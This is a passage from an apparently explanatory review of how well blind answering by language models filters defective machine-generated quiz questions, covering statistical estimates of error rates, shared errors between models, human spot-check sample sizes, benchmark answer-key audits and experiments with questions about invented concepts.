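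Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how often a model must repeat an answer for the repetition to prove it right. L measures how widely the model's wrong answers scatter, with the most common one making up at most 1/L of them. No wrong answer can then make up more than 1/L of all the model's answers, so any answer that does must be right. If the wrong answers split evenly between two alternatives, L is 2 and an answer must make up more than 50% of the total. If they are all the same, L is 1 and no amount of agreement is enough.

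For three small models reading charts, the typical L was between 1.33 and 1.5 on questions where the most common answer was wrong. That corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%, and about half of those questions would have needed a higher threshold. The rule is hard to apply to a new quiz because measuring L requires the correct answers.

### Estimating error rates without correct answers

The match rate alone is not enough to work out the residual defect rate. In the worked example, the student with shared errors kept 822 items, 6.9% of them defective. A student with independent errors that was right on 95% of sound items would also keep 822, but only 1.7% of them would be defective.

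Dawid and Skene (1979) studied this problem in medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* shows how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and works out how often each observer departs from them. It then gives more weight to the observers that seem more accurate, revises the provisional answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

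Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why two observers are too few to estimate how often each one is wrong. A yes-or-no diagnosis has five unknowns: how common the disease is, and each observer's rates of false positives and false negatives. Two observers sort patients into four groups (both yes, both no, and two kinds of disagreement), which supply only three independent numbers once the total is fixed. Three observers supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, and three is also the minimum when there are more than two possible answers, as in most quizzes. Without further assumptions, the model that wrote the questions and one model that answers them are therefore not enough, and the quiz maker needs at least one more model to answer without the key.

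An exception arises when two observers assess two populations with different rates of disease, because this gives six numbers for six unknowns. A quiz maker could try the equivalent with two batches of items, one from a careful teacher and one from a careless teacher. But the error rates must be the same in both batches, which is hard to believe when the two teachers make different kinds of mistakes.

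All of these methods also assume that observers err independently once the true answer is fixed. If observers tend to make the same mistakes, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and underestimates their error rates. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The method estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. The second radiologist's figure may be the highest because that radiologist was the least accurate, or because the first and third made the same mistakes. On a quiz, the method could likewise underrate the one model that answers a misleading question correctly.

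Gorbett and colleagues checked how the method performs when models share errors. They used it to estimate the highest rate at which the two models in each pair could both accept a false claim, then compared that estimate with the true rate. For the models' text answers, the true rate exceeded the estimated maximum in 132 of 379 pairs, including 51 of 78 on claims about film reviews.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption altogether because language models share so much of their training data. Without that assumption, the answers determine only a range of possible error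 rates.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share errors without an answer key or an assumption of independence. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The rate at which this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for the rate of their shared errors.

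Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, but the actual rate of shared error is 10%. The floor leaves out the other four pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim, which made its answers wrong but consistent.

The models' answers set no comparable upper limit on how many of the claims they agree on are false. When both models accept the same claim in a pair and reject the other, their answers are the same whether they are both right or both wrong. Judging by the answers alone, every claim they agree on could therefore be false. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, while the consistency floor could prove only that at least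 2% to 11% were.

A quiz maker could apply the same idea by turning an item into two opposite claims. For the shirt question, these might be "the original price was more than $98" and "the original price was $98 or less". This would expose models that say yes to everything, but not two models that both add 20% to the sale price, because both would consistently reject the first claim and accept the second. The quiz maker would also need to write the claims carefully, because two rival options on an ambiguous item may both be true, and a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

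### How many kept items to check by hand

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that adding models cannot close this gap in general. The proof covers models whose answers depend on the truth only through a shared representation, roughly the features of an item that they all pick up. If a sound item and a defective one share those features, the models will treat them the same way. No statistic calculated from their answers can then distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many models answer.

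The remedy is for people to judge a random sample of the items that nobody has reviewed. In the systems Chang and Zhang study, those are the items that the models don't refer to people, and in a blind-answering check they are the items that the check keeps. The sample has to be random because reading the items on which the student seemed least sure may well turn up more defects, but it won't show how common defects are.

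Suppose a quiz maker wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of kept items are defective. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of n items would contain no defects with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So a quiz maker who reads 299 sampled items and finds no defects can claim the 1% bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons and credits it to the statistician Hanley. If none of n cases shows the problem, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Finding no defects in 50 items therefore only rules out rates above about 6%, which would barely exclude the bad case in the worked example.

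A short quiz needs a slightly smaller sample, because each item read leaves fewer unread items that could be defective. If the check kept 822 items, a defect rate above 1% means at least nine defective items, and a sample of 232 with no defects rules that out with the same confidence. Exact calculations like this are worth doing. In Chang and Zhang's example of 1,000 items, with 800 unreviewed, estimating the share of missed items to within five percentage points takes 473 judgements by a general-purpose formula but 192 by an exact calculation. Neither figure increases with the number of models.

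For a large quiz, a sample of 299 items is enough only if none of them is defective. With one defect in the sample, the quiz maker has to read just over 470 items to support the same claim, and with two defects just under 630. It's best to choose the sample size in advance, since reading on until the results look good weakens the guarantee. Even a quiz with a defect rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, will fail the 299-item test nearly 80% of the time, because the sample will contain at least one defect.

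The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample notice every defect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the same 3/n rule but tells readers to check first how thorough the search for harm was. If reviewers spot only four in five defective items, the clean sample has to grow from 299 items to 373. Reviewers should also work out their own answers before looking at the key, for the same reason the student does.

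## Studies that filtered generated questions and then examined what was left

The number of defects left after filtering depends partly on how many there were at the start, which varies enormously between models. Three medical studies measured this initial number with nearly the same design. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had five models write questions about severe short-sightedness. *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2026) did the same for an eye disease caused by diabetes. *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write questions about epilepsy. In each study, every model wrote 60 questions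 from the same list of topics, each with four options, a key and a short explanation. Specialists then judged the keys against a reference standard the researchers had prepared from guidelines and textbooks.

The table shows how many of each model's 60 keys were wrong.

| Model family | High myopia | Diabetic retinopathy | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | not tested | not tested | 1 |
| GPT | 0 | 0 | 3 |
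| Kimi | 3 | not tested | 3 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen | not tested | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| All models | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 69 of 420 (16.4%) |

These counts include some ambiguous questions, because all three studies also counted a key as wrong if another answer was defensible. The zeros do not rule out wrong keys, since a true rate of up to about 5% could plausibly produce none in 60 questions.

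Epilepsy may be a harder subject to write questions about, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, especially as the epilepsy study mostly used newer versions of the same models. The two eye studies selected each model's reasoning mode in its public app. Li and colleagues instead used the companies' programming interfaces, with the same settings for every model where possible, so some models may have reasoned less before writing. The epilepsy reviewers also seem to have been much stricter. They judged only 2 of 420 questions usable without changes, whereas the retinopathy reviewers approved 252 of 300.

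The retinopathy and epilepsy papers report identical figures, including confidence intervals, for how well their reviewers agreed on five rating scales. Different reviewers scoring different questions would almost never produce this, so the agreement figures in at least one of the papers are probably wrong. The counts of wrong answer keys may still be correct, but I would trust the differences between models within each study more than the differences between studies.

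The quality of the questions left after filtering depends heavily on the teacher that wrote them. The student with shared errors in the earlier worked example matches 90% of right keys and 30% of wrong ones. If it checked the epilepsy questions, about 17% of the Doubao questions it kept would still have wrong keys, compared with about 0.6% of the Claude questions. It would also miss most of the reviewers' other complaints. They wanted substantial revisions to 299 of the 420 questions, while only 69 had wrong keys. They gave particularly low marks to the wrong options, which were often implausible, and the filter would miss this flaw because a student can easily answer such questions without seeing the key.

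In the test-writing experiment by Zheng and colleagues, automatic checks also excluded more of the harder questions, removing 4% of those that the writing models had labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. They excluded 6% of single-answer multiple-choice questions and 15% of open-ended ones. The excluded questions were not confirmed to be defective. The model that judges quality is given the key and a few sample answers, and a hard but sound question may attract varied answers that make it look ambiguous.

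Two people also read a sample of these questions, including some that the checks had excluded. At least one reader found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 questions, or 3.4%. The published agreement rate implies that both readers objected to only one of the five. Even a human estimate of the defect rate can therefore depend heavily on whether one reader's objection is enough to count a question as defective.

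### What passed the round-trip filter

Papers often report only how many questions a filter removed. That count doesn't show how many defects remain or how many of the removed questions were good.

Alberti and colleagues ran their round-trip filter on questions about eight million Wikipedia passages. Two sets of models, trained on different example questions, each wrote and answered a question about every passage. The filter removed 70% of the first set's questions and 60% of the second's. The researchers then inspected small samples of both kept and removed questions, and found that 39% of the 46 that had passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had been removed.

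Most of the questions that passed were therefore still wrong. If the samples were typical, about a quarter of all the questions were correct before filtering, and the filter threw away between 38% and 49% of the correct ones. A match roughly doubled the odds that a question was correct. That gain is modest, possibly in part because the writing and answering models shared errors. Both were built on BERT, an early language model, and had learned from the same labelled examples.

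Even so, the filter improved the generated questions as training data. Models that first trained on filtered questions did better on SQuAD2, a reading test, than models that first trained on unfiltered ones. In one comparison, adding three million generated examples raised the share of exactly correct answers from 78.7% to 80.1%, but the filter accounts for only part of that gain.

### Errors before and after a panel of models

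Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a fuller before-and-after measurement in *SynthAVE*, although they studied product labels rather than quiz questions. The Amazon researchers generated 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. Each description came with a claim, such as that the product's colour is silver, and a label stating whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label works like the answer key to a three-option question. Seven models, each given three different prompts, then chose labels themselves, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the original label.

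The majority answer and the original label matched in 88.9% of cases, and the researchers accepted those labels without reading them. An expert decided the remaining 1,416 cases, finding the majority right in 786, the original label right in 470, and neither right in 160. Deleting every mismatch would have discarded the 470 correct labels, and always trusting the majority would have replaced them with wrong ones.

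To estimate the errors among the accepted labels, an expert read 400 of them, including 100 on which the models had been unanimous. The expert overturned 12, all from the 300 that were not unanimous. After weighting these results by how common each group was, Scarinci and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the original labels were wrong, and that 2.1% were still wrong after the expert had settled the mismatches.

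The 2.1% figure assumes that the expert was always right about the mismatches and that unanimous labels contain no errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, which would raise the overall estimate to 3.2%. A second annotator, who couldn't see the panel's choice, agreed with the first on 395 of the 400 labels. Since the first annotator overturned 12 labels, the second must have overturned at least seven of them, not only five labels as the paper states. The second annotator's labels therefore support the first estimate, but not the lower error rate that the paper derives from them.

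Unanimity among the 21 judgements is a useful signal here, but the judges' errors overlapped so much that Scarinci and colleagues estimated the judgements were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

Quiz makers may get worse results than these. Each description contains everything needed to choose a label, so the models mainly have to read carefully. Questions that require outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning give the models more chances to make the same mistake.

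### Questions that students rejected

VitalSource, a company that adds automatically generated practice questions to electronic textbooks, withdraws a question if students' scores on it are too low or if more than one of the first 100 students gives it a thumbs-down. Dittel, Clark and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict these withdrawals by answering questions without the key (*Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions*).

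The study used 54 fill-in-the-blank questions from a university chemistry course. VitalSource's software made each one by removing a word from a sentence in the textbook, without using a large language model. Half of the questions (27) met the criteria for withdrawal. GPT-4 supplied the missing word in 43 of the 54 questions (80%), while students' first attempts were correct 41% of the time.

GPT-4 got 11 questions wrong, including eight of the 27 bad ones. Choosing 11 questions at random would have caught five or six bad ones. Removing the questions GPT-4 got wrong would have reduced the share of bad questions only from 50% to 44%. When the researchers also showed GPT-4 the surrounding paragraph, it got eight questions wrong, six of them bad.

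The failures revealed some real defects. In one question, the key for "characteristic ______ of waves" was "phenomenon", but GPT-4 answered "property", which fits equally well, so the question was ambiguous. But GPT-4 correctly completed "hydrogen peroxide" in another question that several students had marked down because they thought the sentence merely illustrated a more important idea and wasn't worth remembering.

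GPT-4 therefore didn't miss 19 wrong keys. Many of the questions it let through may have been hard, dull or unhelpful, which are faults that blind answering isn't designed to find. The study is better evidence that a quiz can pass the check and still serve students badly. It also shows that human review can be a poor standard of comparison. All 54 questions had already passed a review by people who mostly weren't subject experts and who read them in a spreadsheet, without the textbook.

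### Comparing the three filters

The published counts allow a rough comparison. For Scarinci and colleagues, the table shows the result if they had deleted every mismatch instead of sending it to an expert. "Defective" means whatever each study counted as bad, including student complaints in the chemistry course.

| Study | Defective before | Defective among kept | Defects caught | Sound items removed |
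|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberti and colleagues | about 75% | 61% | 67–76% | 38–49% |
| Dittel and colleagues | 50% | 44% | 30% | 11% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 9.5% | 2.4% | 78% | 4% |

The first and last filters caught similar shares of the defects, but Alberti and colleagues' filter left mostly wrong questions, while the other left mostly correct labels. This is mainly because Alberti and colleagues started with far more bad questions and their filter removed far more of the good ones. The share of defects caught is a poor guide to the quality of the final set unless the starting defect rate is also known.

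### A blind check of repaired questions

In *FactoryBench*, a solver reproduced 19 of 20 stored answers in a blind check, but the check covers less than that result might suggest. The questions concern recordings from industrial robots, and the test makers produced them from templates, not with a language model. They used the check to confirm that they had repaired faulty questions. The paper describes the checker only as "an independent solver" and the check as "the closest thing to an independent human attempt", so the solver could have been a person or a model.

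With only 20 questions, the true rate of mismatches could be as high as about 22%. All 20 came from the two lowest of the test's four levels, where questions ask about the robot's current state or the effects of a fault. Third-level questions, which ask what would have happened if a fault had occurred, are much harder to check this way. In a separate trial, a robotics expert with analysis software answered 46 of 50 questions from the first two levels fully correctly, but only 3 of 10 from the third. A blind check by the same expert would have flagged most of the third-level questions even if their answer keys were correct.

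### Filters that judge a question without solving it

Some filters apply fixed rules instead of trying to answer the questions. Shintani (2026), in *Self-hosted Lecture-to-Quiz*, used a fairly small model to write 120 questions from lecture notes on entropy. A program then checked, among other things, that each question had five options, that exactly one was marked correct and that no other option had the same numerical value as the marked one. All 120 questions passed, after two extra attempts at writing. Eight received warnings, seven of them because the question didn't seem to say how to round the answer.

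Such rules are easy to run and catch some ambiguous items that a student might answer correctly by luck. But they don't test which option is right. If the shirt question had a fifth price, it would pass even with a key of $96, because its prices would all be different and only one would be marked correct.

A model can apply less mechanical criteria. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) used GPT-5 to write questions for testing search systems on financial reports, US law and patents, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano to judge them on five criteria. A question had to make sense without its source document, avoid giving away the answer, require exactly the chosen facts, be clear, and have a single answer that those facts supported. Cho and Lee rejected any question that failed even one criterion. Checking the last criterion also involved generating an answer, so the filter wasn't purely judging questions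 without answering them.

Researchers reviewed 120 questions that had passed and 120 that had not, using the same criteria as the model. They found faults in 12 of the passed questions (10%) and judged 59 of the rejected ones to be fine. A similar filter for the facts behind the questions let through 8 faulty facts out of 120 and rejected 51 sound ones. Cho and Lee report that the two filters together missed faults in 4.2% of items, but that total includes rejected items. Among the items that passed, 8.3% had faults.

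They also report that the filters caught 84% of faulty questions and 90% of faulty facts, and that 51% of the rejected questions and 58% of the rejected facts were faulty. The 84% and 90% figures depend on the sample containing equal numbers of passed and rejected items. If the question filter rejected only a fifth of all questions, for example, and the share of faulty questions in each group stayed the same, it would have caught about 56% of the faulty ones. If it rejected four fifths, it would have caught about 95%.

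These results can't show whether judging works better than blind answering, because the two methods detect different faults. A judge can reject a question that contains its own answer, while a blind student would probably answer it correctly and let it through. But none of the five criteria directly covers whether the recorded answer is right. The reviewers applied the same criteria, so the 10% of faults they found may leave out wrong answer keys.

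## Audits that use model disagreement to find wrong keys in published tests

People write most published tests, but researchers look for mistakes in them in much the same way as in machine-written questions. They have several models answer each item without the key, then investigate the items where the answers and the key differ. Their results show how often a mismatch means the key is wrong, which a quiz maker who deletes every mismatch never finds out.

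In an early example, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of four models to decide whether short texts were consistent with their sources, and compared the results with the labels in four existing datasets. The models disagreed with the label on 182 of 640 examples. Two of the researchers then judged those examples without seeing the label or the models' answer, and found the label wrong in 84 of them, or 46%. Where the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

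### What happened to the flagged items

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of getting an item right changes with ability. Land and Bikel compared two curves for each item, one on which the ablest models always match the key and one on which they never do, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted its results better.

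One audit flagged 874 items. The key was wrong or subjective (another answer was just as acceptable) in 81% of them, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. With the subjective items set aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys.

These figures are less informative about ordinary quiz questions than they look, because all but 32 of the flagged items came from tests that ask which of two or more responses to a request is best. Many of the keys to those items came from mechanical rules. In one test, the key ranked a one-sentence summary above a full recipe as the response to a request for a snail recipe.

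The few flags on ordinary multiple-choice questions did point to real defects. Land and Bikel read the 16 most strongly flagged questions in a set of competition maths questions, and each had two options that gave the same answer in different notation. In one flagged school maths problem, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The key gave the total as 150, but the correct answer is 240, which was not among the options.

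In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found that wrong keys were much rarer among the questions they flagged. They ran ten models on 48,662 cybersecurity questions from eight tests and flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer other than the key. GPT-5.4, one of the ten models, then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources such as official records of software vulnerabilities. It classified the key as wrong in 238 cases (23.8%), the key as correct in 653, and both the key and the models' answer as wrong in 16. The other 91 checks were inconclusive. One wrong key gave the length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content as 60 bytes instead of 52.

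Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, audited medical exam questions. All twelve of their models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the keyed one. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered each of the 107 questions and then rated the key. A second model reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection to it. The objection stood for 59 of the 94 questions (63%) and for 65 of all 107.

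The same two-step review upheld objections to only 60 of 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed with one another. Disagreement among the models was therefore much weaker evidence against a key than broad agreement on a different answer.

In the statistics study *Beyond Accuracy*, one of the two wrong keys listed the correct three sampling methods with the first two swapped. The paper doesn't give the number of flagged questions, so the share of them with wrong keys is unknown.

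The table compares the audits that published enough to calculate a share.

| Audit | Models | Flagging rule | What counts as a defect | Share of checked flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 4 | Combined answer differs from the label | Wrong label | 46% |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | Ablest models tend to miss the key | Wrong or subjective key | 81% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | At least half choose the same other answer | Wrong key, models' answer right | 24% |
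| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 | All miss the key | Wrong or outdated key, second defensible answer, or ambiguity | 61% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 | All miss the key | Wrong key only | 17% |

### Why a mismatch means more in some tests than in others

Much of the range comes from the definition of a defect. The last two rows describe the same 107 medical questions. The reviewers considered 65 of them defective, but only 18 had wrong keys. Most of the other defective questions were ambiguous or had another answer that was equally defensible. If only wrong keys count as defects, the medical audit confirmed a smaller share of its flags than the cybersecurity audit did.

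Wrong keys also seem to be a small part of the problem with published tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen tests and read every item that at least one of several models had missed. They found 26 wrong keys and 310 badly written questions in the fourteen tests for which they counted the two separately. One of the badly written questions began with ten cattle stalls and then divided new cows among "the twenty stalls". Nearly two thirds of the 310 came from three reading tests, where many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

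The right definition of a real catch depends on what the quiz maker plans to do with a mismatch. A quiz maker who deletes flagged items should count ambiguous ones, because they don't belong in a quiz, but one who replaces the key with the models' answer should count only items where the key is wrong and the models' answer is right. The second reviewer rejected the key and chose the models' answer on only 45 of the 94 medical questions where most models agreed on a different answer from the key, so replacing the key automatically would have been wrong, or at least disputable, about half the time.

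The share of wrong labels in a dataset also affects how often a disagreement exposes one. In data from Nahum and colleagues, with the same models and rule, 28% of disagreements exposed a wrong label in the dataset where 6% of labels were wrong, and 62% did in the dataset where 21% were wrong.

In the worked example with 1,000 generated items, the student with shared errors rejected 178 items, of which 93 (52%) were defective. If only 3% of the items had been defective instead of 15%, only 16% of the same student's rejections would have been justified. Good published tests can have defect rates this low or lower. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested its warning signals on 373 items from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, and expert reviewers had found only nine of them flawed. A student that missed a tenth of the sound items would reject about 36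 of them and catch at most nine flawed ones. A weak teacher can produce wrong keys at a much higher rate, so a mismatch on one of its questions is better evidence of a defect.

Hard items produce false alarms because capable models get them wrong. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. They counted all six as false alarms because two independent experts had answered each question correctly, so they assumed the keys were right. On such questions, weaker models guess more or less at random while stronger ones settle on a tempting wrong option, which is the same pattern that a wrong key produces.

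Difficulty probably also explains part of the low figure in cybersecurity. AthenaBench, which consists almost entirely of analysis questions, accounted for 795 of the 1,140 flags. Some of its questions require a severity rating that combines eight judgements, and changing any one of them changes the answer. Another 216 flags came from SecEval, where many questions have several correct options. Models often gave only one letter on these questions, so some of the flags may reflect a misunderstanding of the format.

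The accuracy of these audits depends on the number and strength of the models. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with smaller panels and looked at the 100 most suspicious items each time, again leaving out the subjective ones. The share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. A blind check with one student provides even less evidence about whether a key is wrong.

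They also compared their method with ranking items by how many models missed the key. Among the top 874 items, 66% had defects when the ranking used every model, and 79% did when it used only the ten strongest. The full statistical method reached 81%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using only the strongest models, which a quiz maker can do without item response theory by choosing the best available model as the student.

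### When the final judge is also a model

A high confirmation rate is weaker evidence if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the models that flagged the items. Land and Bikel's labels came from GPT-5.4, which read arguments from models on both sides. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that the judge shares with the other 113 models. The researchers read the most suspicious items themselves and found that the judge caught many real failures but sometimes defended a key when "subjective" would have been a better label.

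The judge in the cybersecurity audit could consult outside sources, and it upheld the key in most cases even though at least half of the models had chosen another answer. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were mistakes and two could not be settled from the sources. These results make the 23.8% figure fairly trustworthy as an estimate for these tests.

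The medical audit has no comparable check, because no clinician reviewed the flagged keys. The auditing model could also see the key when it chose its own answer. This would tend to make it accept wrong keys, but it would also tend to confirm false alarms where it shared the twelve models' mistakes. Readers can't tell from the audit which effect was larger.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine tests for items on which models with high overall scores did no better than models with low ones. In the best case, human reviewers found clear flaws in 84% of the flagged items.

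Some test makers use both models and human experts as judges. For *MMGist* (2026), a collection of questions about images, the developers used the answers of twelve models to flag suspicious items, then had five models from different companies review the flagged items. Human experts checked every item that the five models labeled faulty, and the developers removed 1,569. The experts could prevent good items from being deleted, but they didn't see flagged items that the five models had wrongly cleared.

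Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, flagged questions without judging whether their keys were wrong. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images, every readable answer from their three models was the same option, and it wasn't the key. They called these questions only candidates for review because the models often made the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

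Their audit also shows how easily a leaked key can ruin the comparison. An earlier version of their software sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key, and fixing that fault multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

### Errors that produce no flag

Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds because their method doesn't flag a wrong key that every model reproduces. One example they give is an ambiguous question that all the models interpret the same way as its author. Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label whenever the models agreed with it. Land and Bikel dropped about 1,660 items on which every ordinary language model matched the key, because their method requires some variation in the answers.

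The same gap affects tests of how many errors an audit catches. Truong and colleagues measured their method against a list of 88 invalid questions among 997 school maths problems, and found that each of their signals missed some. But the list came from a project by Vendrow and colleagues, who had used disagreements between models to decide which questions to inspect. A method could therefore find all 88 and still miss every error that the models share.

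Checking unflagged items gives some idea of what the flags miss. In Land and Bikel's audit, GPT-5.4 found defects in 81% of flagged items, or about 710, and in 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items, or about 550. The flags therefore caught only a little over half of the defects that GPT-5.4 recognised.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the auditor a random sample of 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, unlabeled and mixed in with the others. The auditor flagged none of them. However, a clean sample of 60 is still consistent with a defect rate of nearly 5%, or about 70 bad questions among the 1,448 that every model answered correctly. That is more than the 65 found among the questions every model missed. The auditor could also have made the same error as the twelve models.

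## Experiments with questions that have no answer

If every question in an experiment is defective, each answer that matches the key is a known failure of the check. Such an experiment can therefore count the defects that every model passes, which an audit can't. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had thirteen language models write quiz questions about things that don't exist, then had the same models answer them without the answer key.

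### Quizzes about invented concepts

The models came from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families. Every model wrote 20 direct questions and 20 passage questions on each of 17 college subjects, for a total of 8,840 questions. For a direct question, the model made up a concept and wrote a four-option question about it, with an answer key. For a passage question, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about an invented concept, then a question that could be answered from the paragraph. It was instructed to treat the concept as real. One direct question asks which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith.

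Each answering model received the question in a new conversation, with the options shuffled and without the paragraph. Random guessing would have matched the key 25% of the time.

| | Direct questions | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers that matched the key | 54% | 86% |
| Questions the models answered rather than refused | 89% | 98% |
| Human guesses that matched the key | 35% | 55% |
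| "Cannot be answered" chosen, when offered | 59% | 28% |

The 54% match rate for unanswerable items, used in the earlier worked example, leaves out refusals, which a quiz filter would count as mismatches. With refusals included, the models matched the key on about 47% of direct questions and 85% of passage questions. Claude 3 Opus refused more than half of the direct questions, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o answered almost all of them. The instructions asked for only a letter, which discouraged refusal.

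Models matched the answer key somewhat more often when the questions came from their own family. On direct questions, the published figures for each pair of models average to a match rate of 57% for a model answering its own questions, 55% for another model from the same family and 53% for a model from a different family. On passage questions, models matched their own keys 87% of the time, barely more than the overall 86%. Choosing a student from another company would therefore have removed very few more of these items.

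### What led the models to the key

The researchers themselves tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions. They did much worse than the models, but they noticed some cues. In a question about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", the only option containing that word was the key. Options that sounded negative were often wrong when the question described the concept favourably.

On passage questions, the human guessers beat chance by 30 percentage points and the models by 61. On direct questions, the margins were 10 and 29 points. Cues that a careful reader can spot might therefore explain about half of the models' margin over chance on passage questions and about a third on direct ones.

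Option length was one such cue. For most of the models that wrote passage questions, the key was the longest option more than half the time, but always picking the longest would have scored far below 86%. Length was a very weak cue on direct questions. Zhou and colleagues also had four of the models rate how predictable each option was as an answer to the question. Picking the most predictable option matched the key on 32% to 34% of direct questions and 49% to 56% of passage questions, similar to the rates for human guesses.

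Memory is an unlikely explanation, because web searches for more than 90% of the invented concepts returned nothing relevant. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX also scored at or barely above chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that newer models extrapolate in similar ways because they learned from similar text. An invented scientific term usually has recognisable parts, so two models may well agree on what such a thing would do if it existed.

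Results for questions the models wrote about details of invented stories, such as the message hidden in an antique locket, fit this explanation. Answers matched the key 54% of the time on direct questions and only 58% on questions written from a full story. A story can develop in many ways, so writing it out first doesn't make its details much easier for another model to guess.

Some common ways of generating and checking quizzes did not prevent the agreement. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched the later keys more often than the earlier ones. Asking four GPT models to reason step by step made little difference. Removing the options did not eliminate the agreement either. A judge model scored each free-text answer 100 for matching the key, 50 for matching a wrong option and 0 otherwise, and the average scores stayed well above zero.

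### Recognising a fictional question

Zhou and colleagues then added a fifth option, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist." GPT-4 Turbo chose it on 90% of direct questions and 67% of passage questions, compared with 9% and 1% for GPT-3.5.

The researchers showed the models the invented paragraphs and asked whether each concept was real. The models recognised 55% as fictional, about twice the rate at which they chose the fifth option on questions written from those paragraphs. GPT-4o recognised 79% of the paragraphs but chose the fifth option on only 33% of the questions. The comparison is slightly unfair because a whole paragraph contains more clues that a concept is invented. Even so, a quiz maker could benefit from asking the model separately whether a concept exists before asking it to answer the question.

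These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest newer test is Jung and Gonen's *PhantomBench* (2026). They built 62,411 names of nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names, and kept only names that were absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six fairly small open models failed to reject the made-up thing 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant.

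The rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that often declined to explain invented names also tended to decline questions about real ones, so a cautious student may reject more good questions. Jung and Gonen report that even leading models often explain invented concepts, especially when the question presumes the concepts exist.

Their measure may be too strict for some of the invented terms. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, can naturally be read as a rash caused by the drug levamisole, and a model that reads it this way has made up little. The test also measures whether a model answers, not whether two models would give the same answer, so it can't replace the match rates above.

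### When the right option is missing

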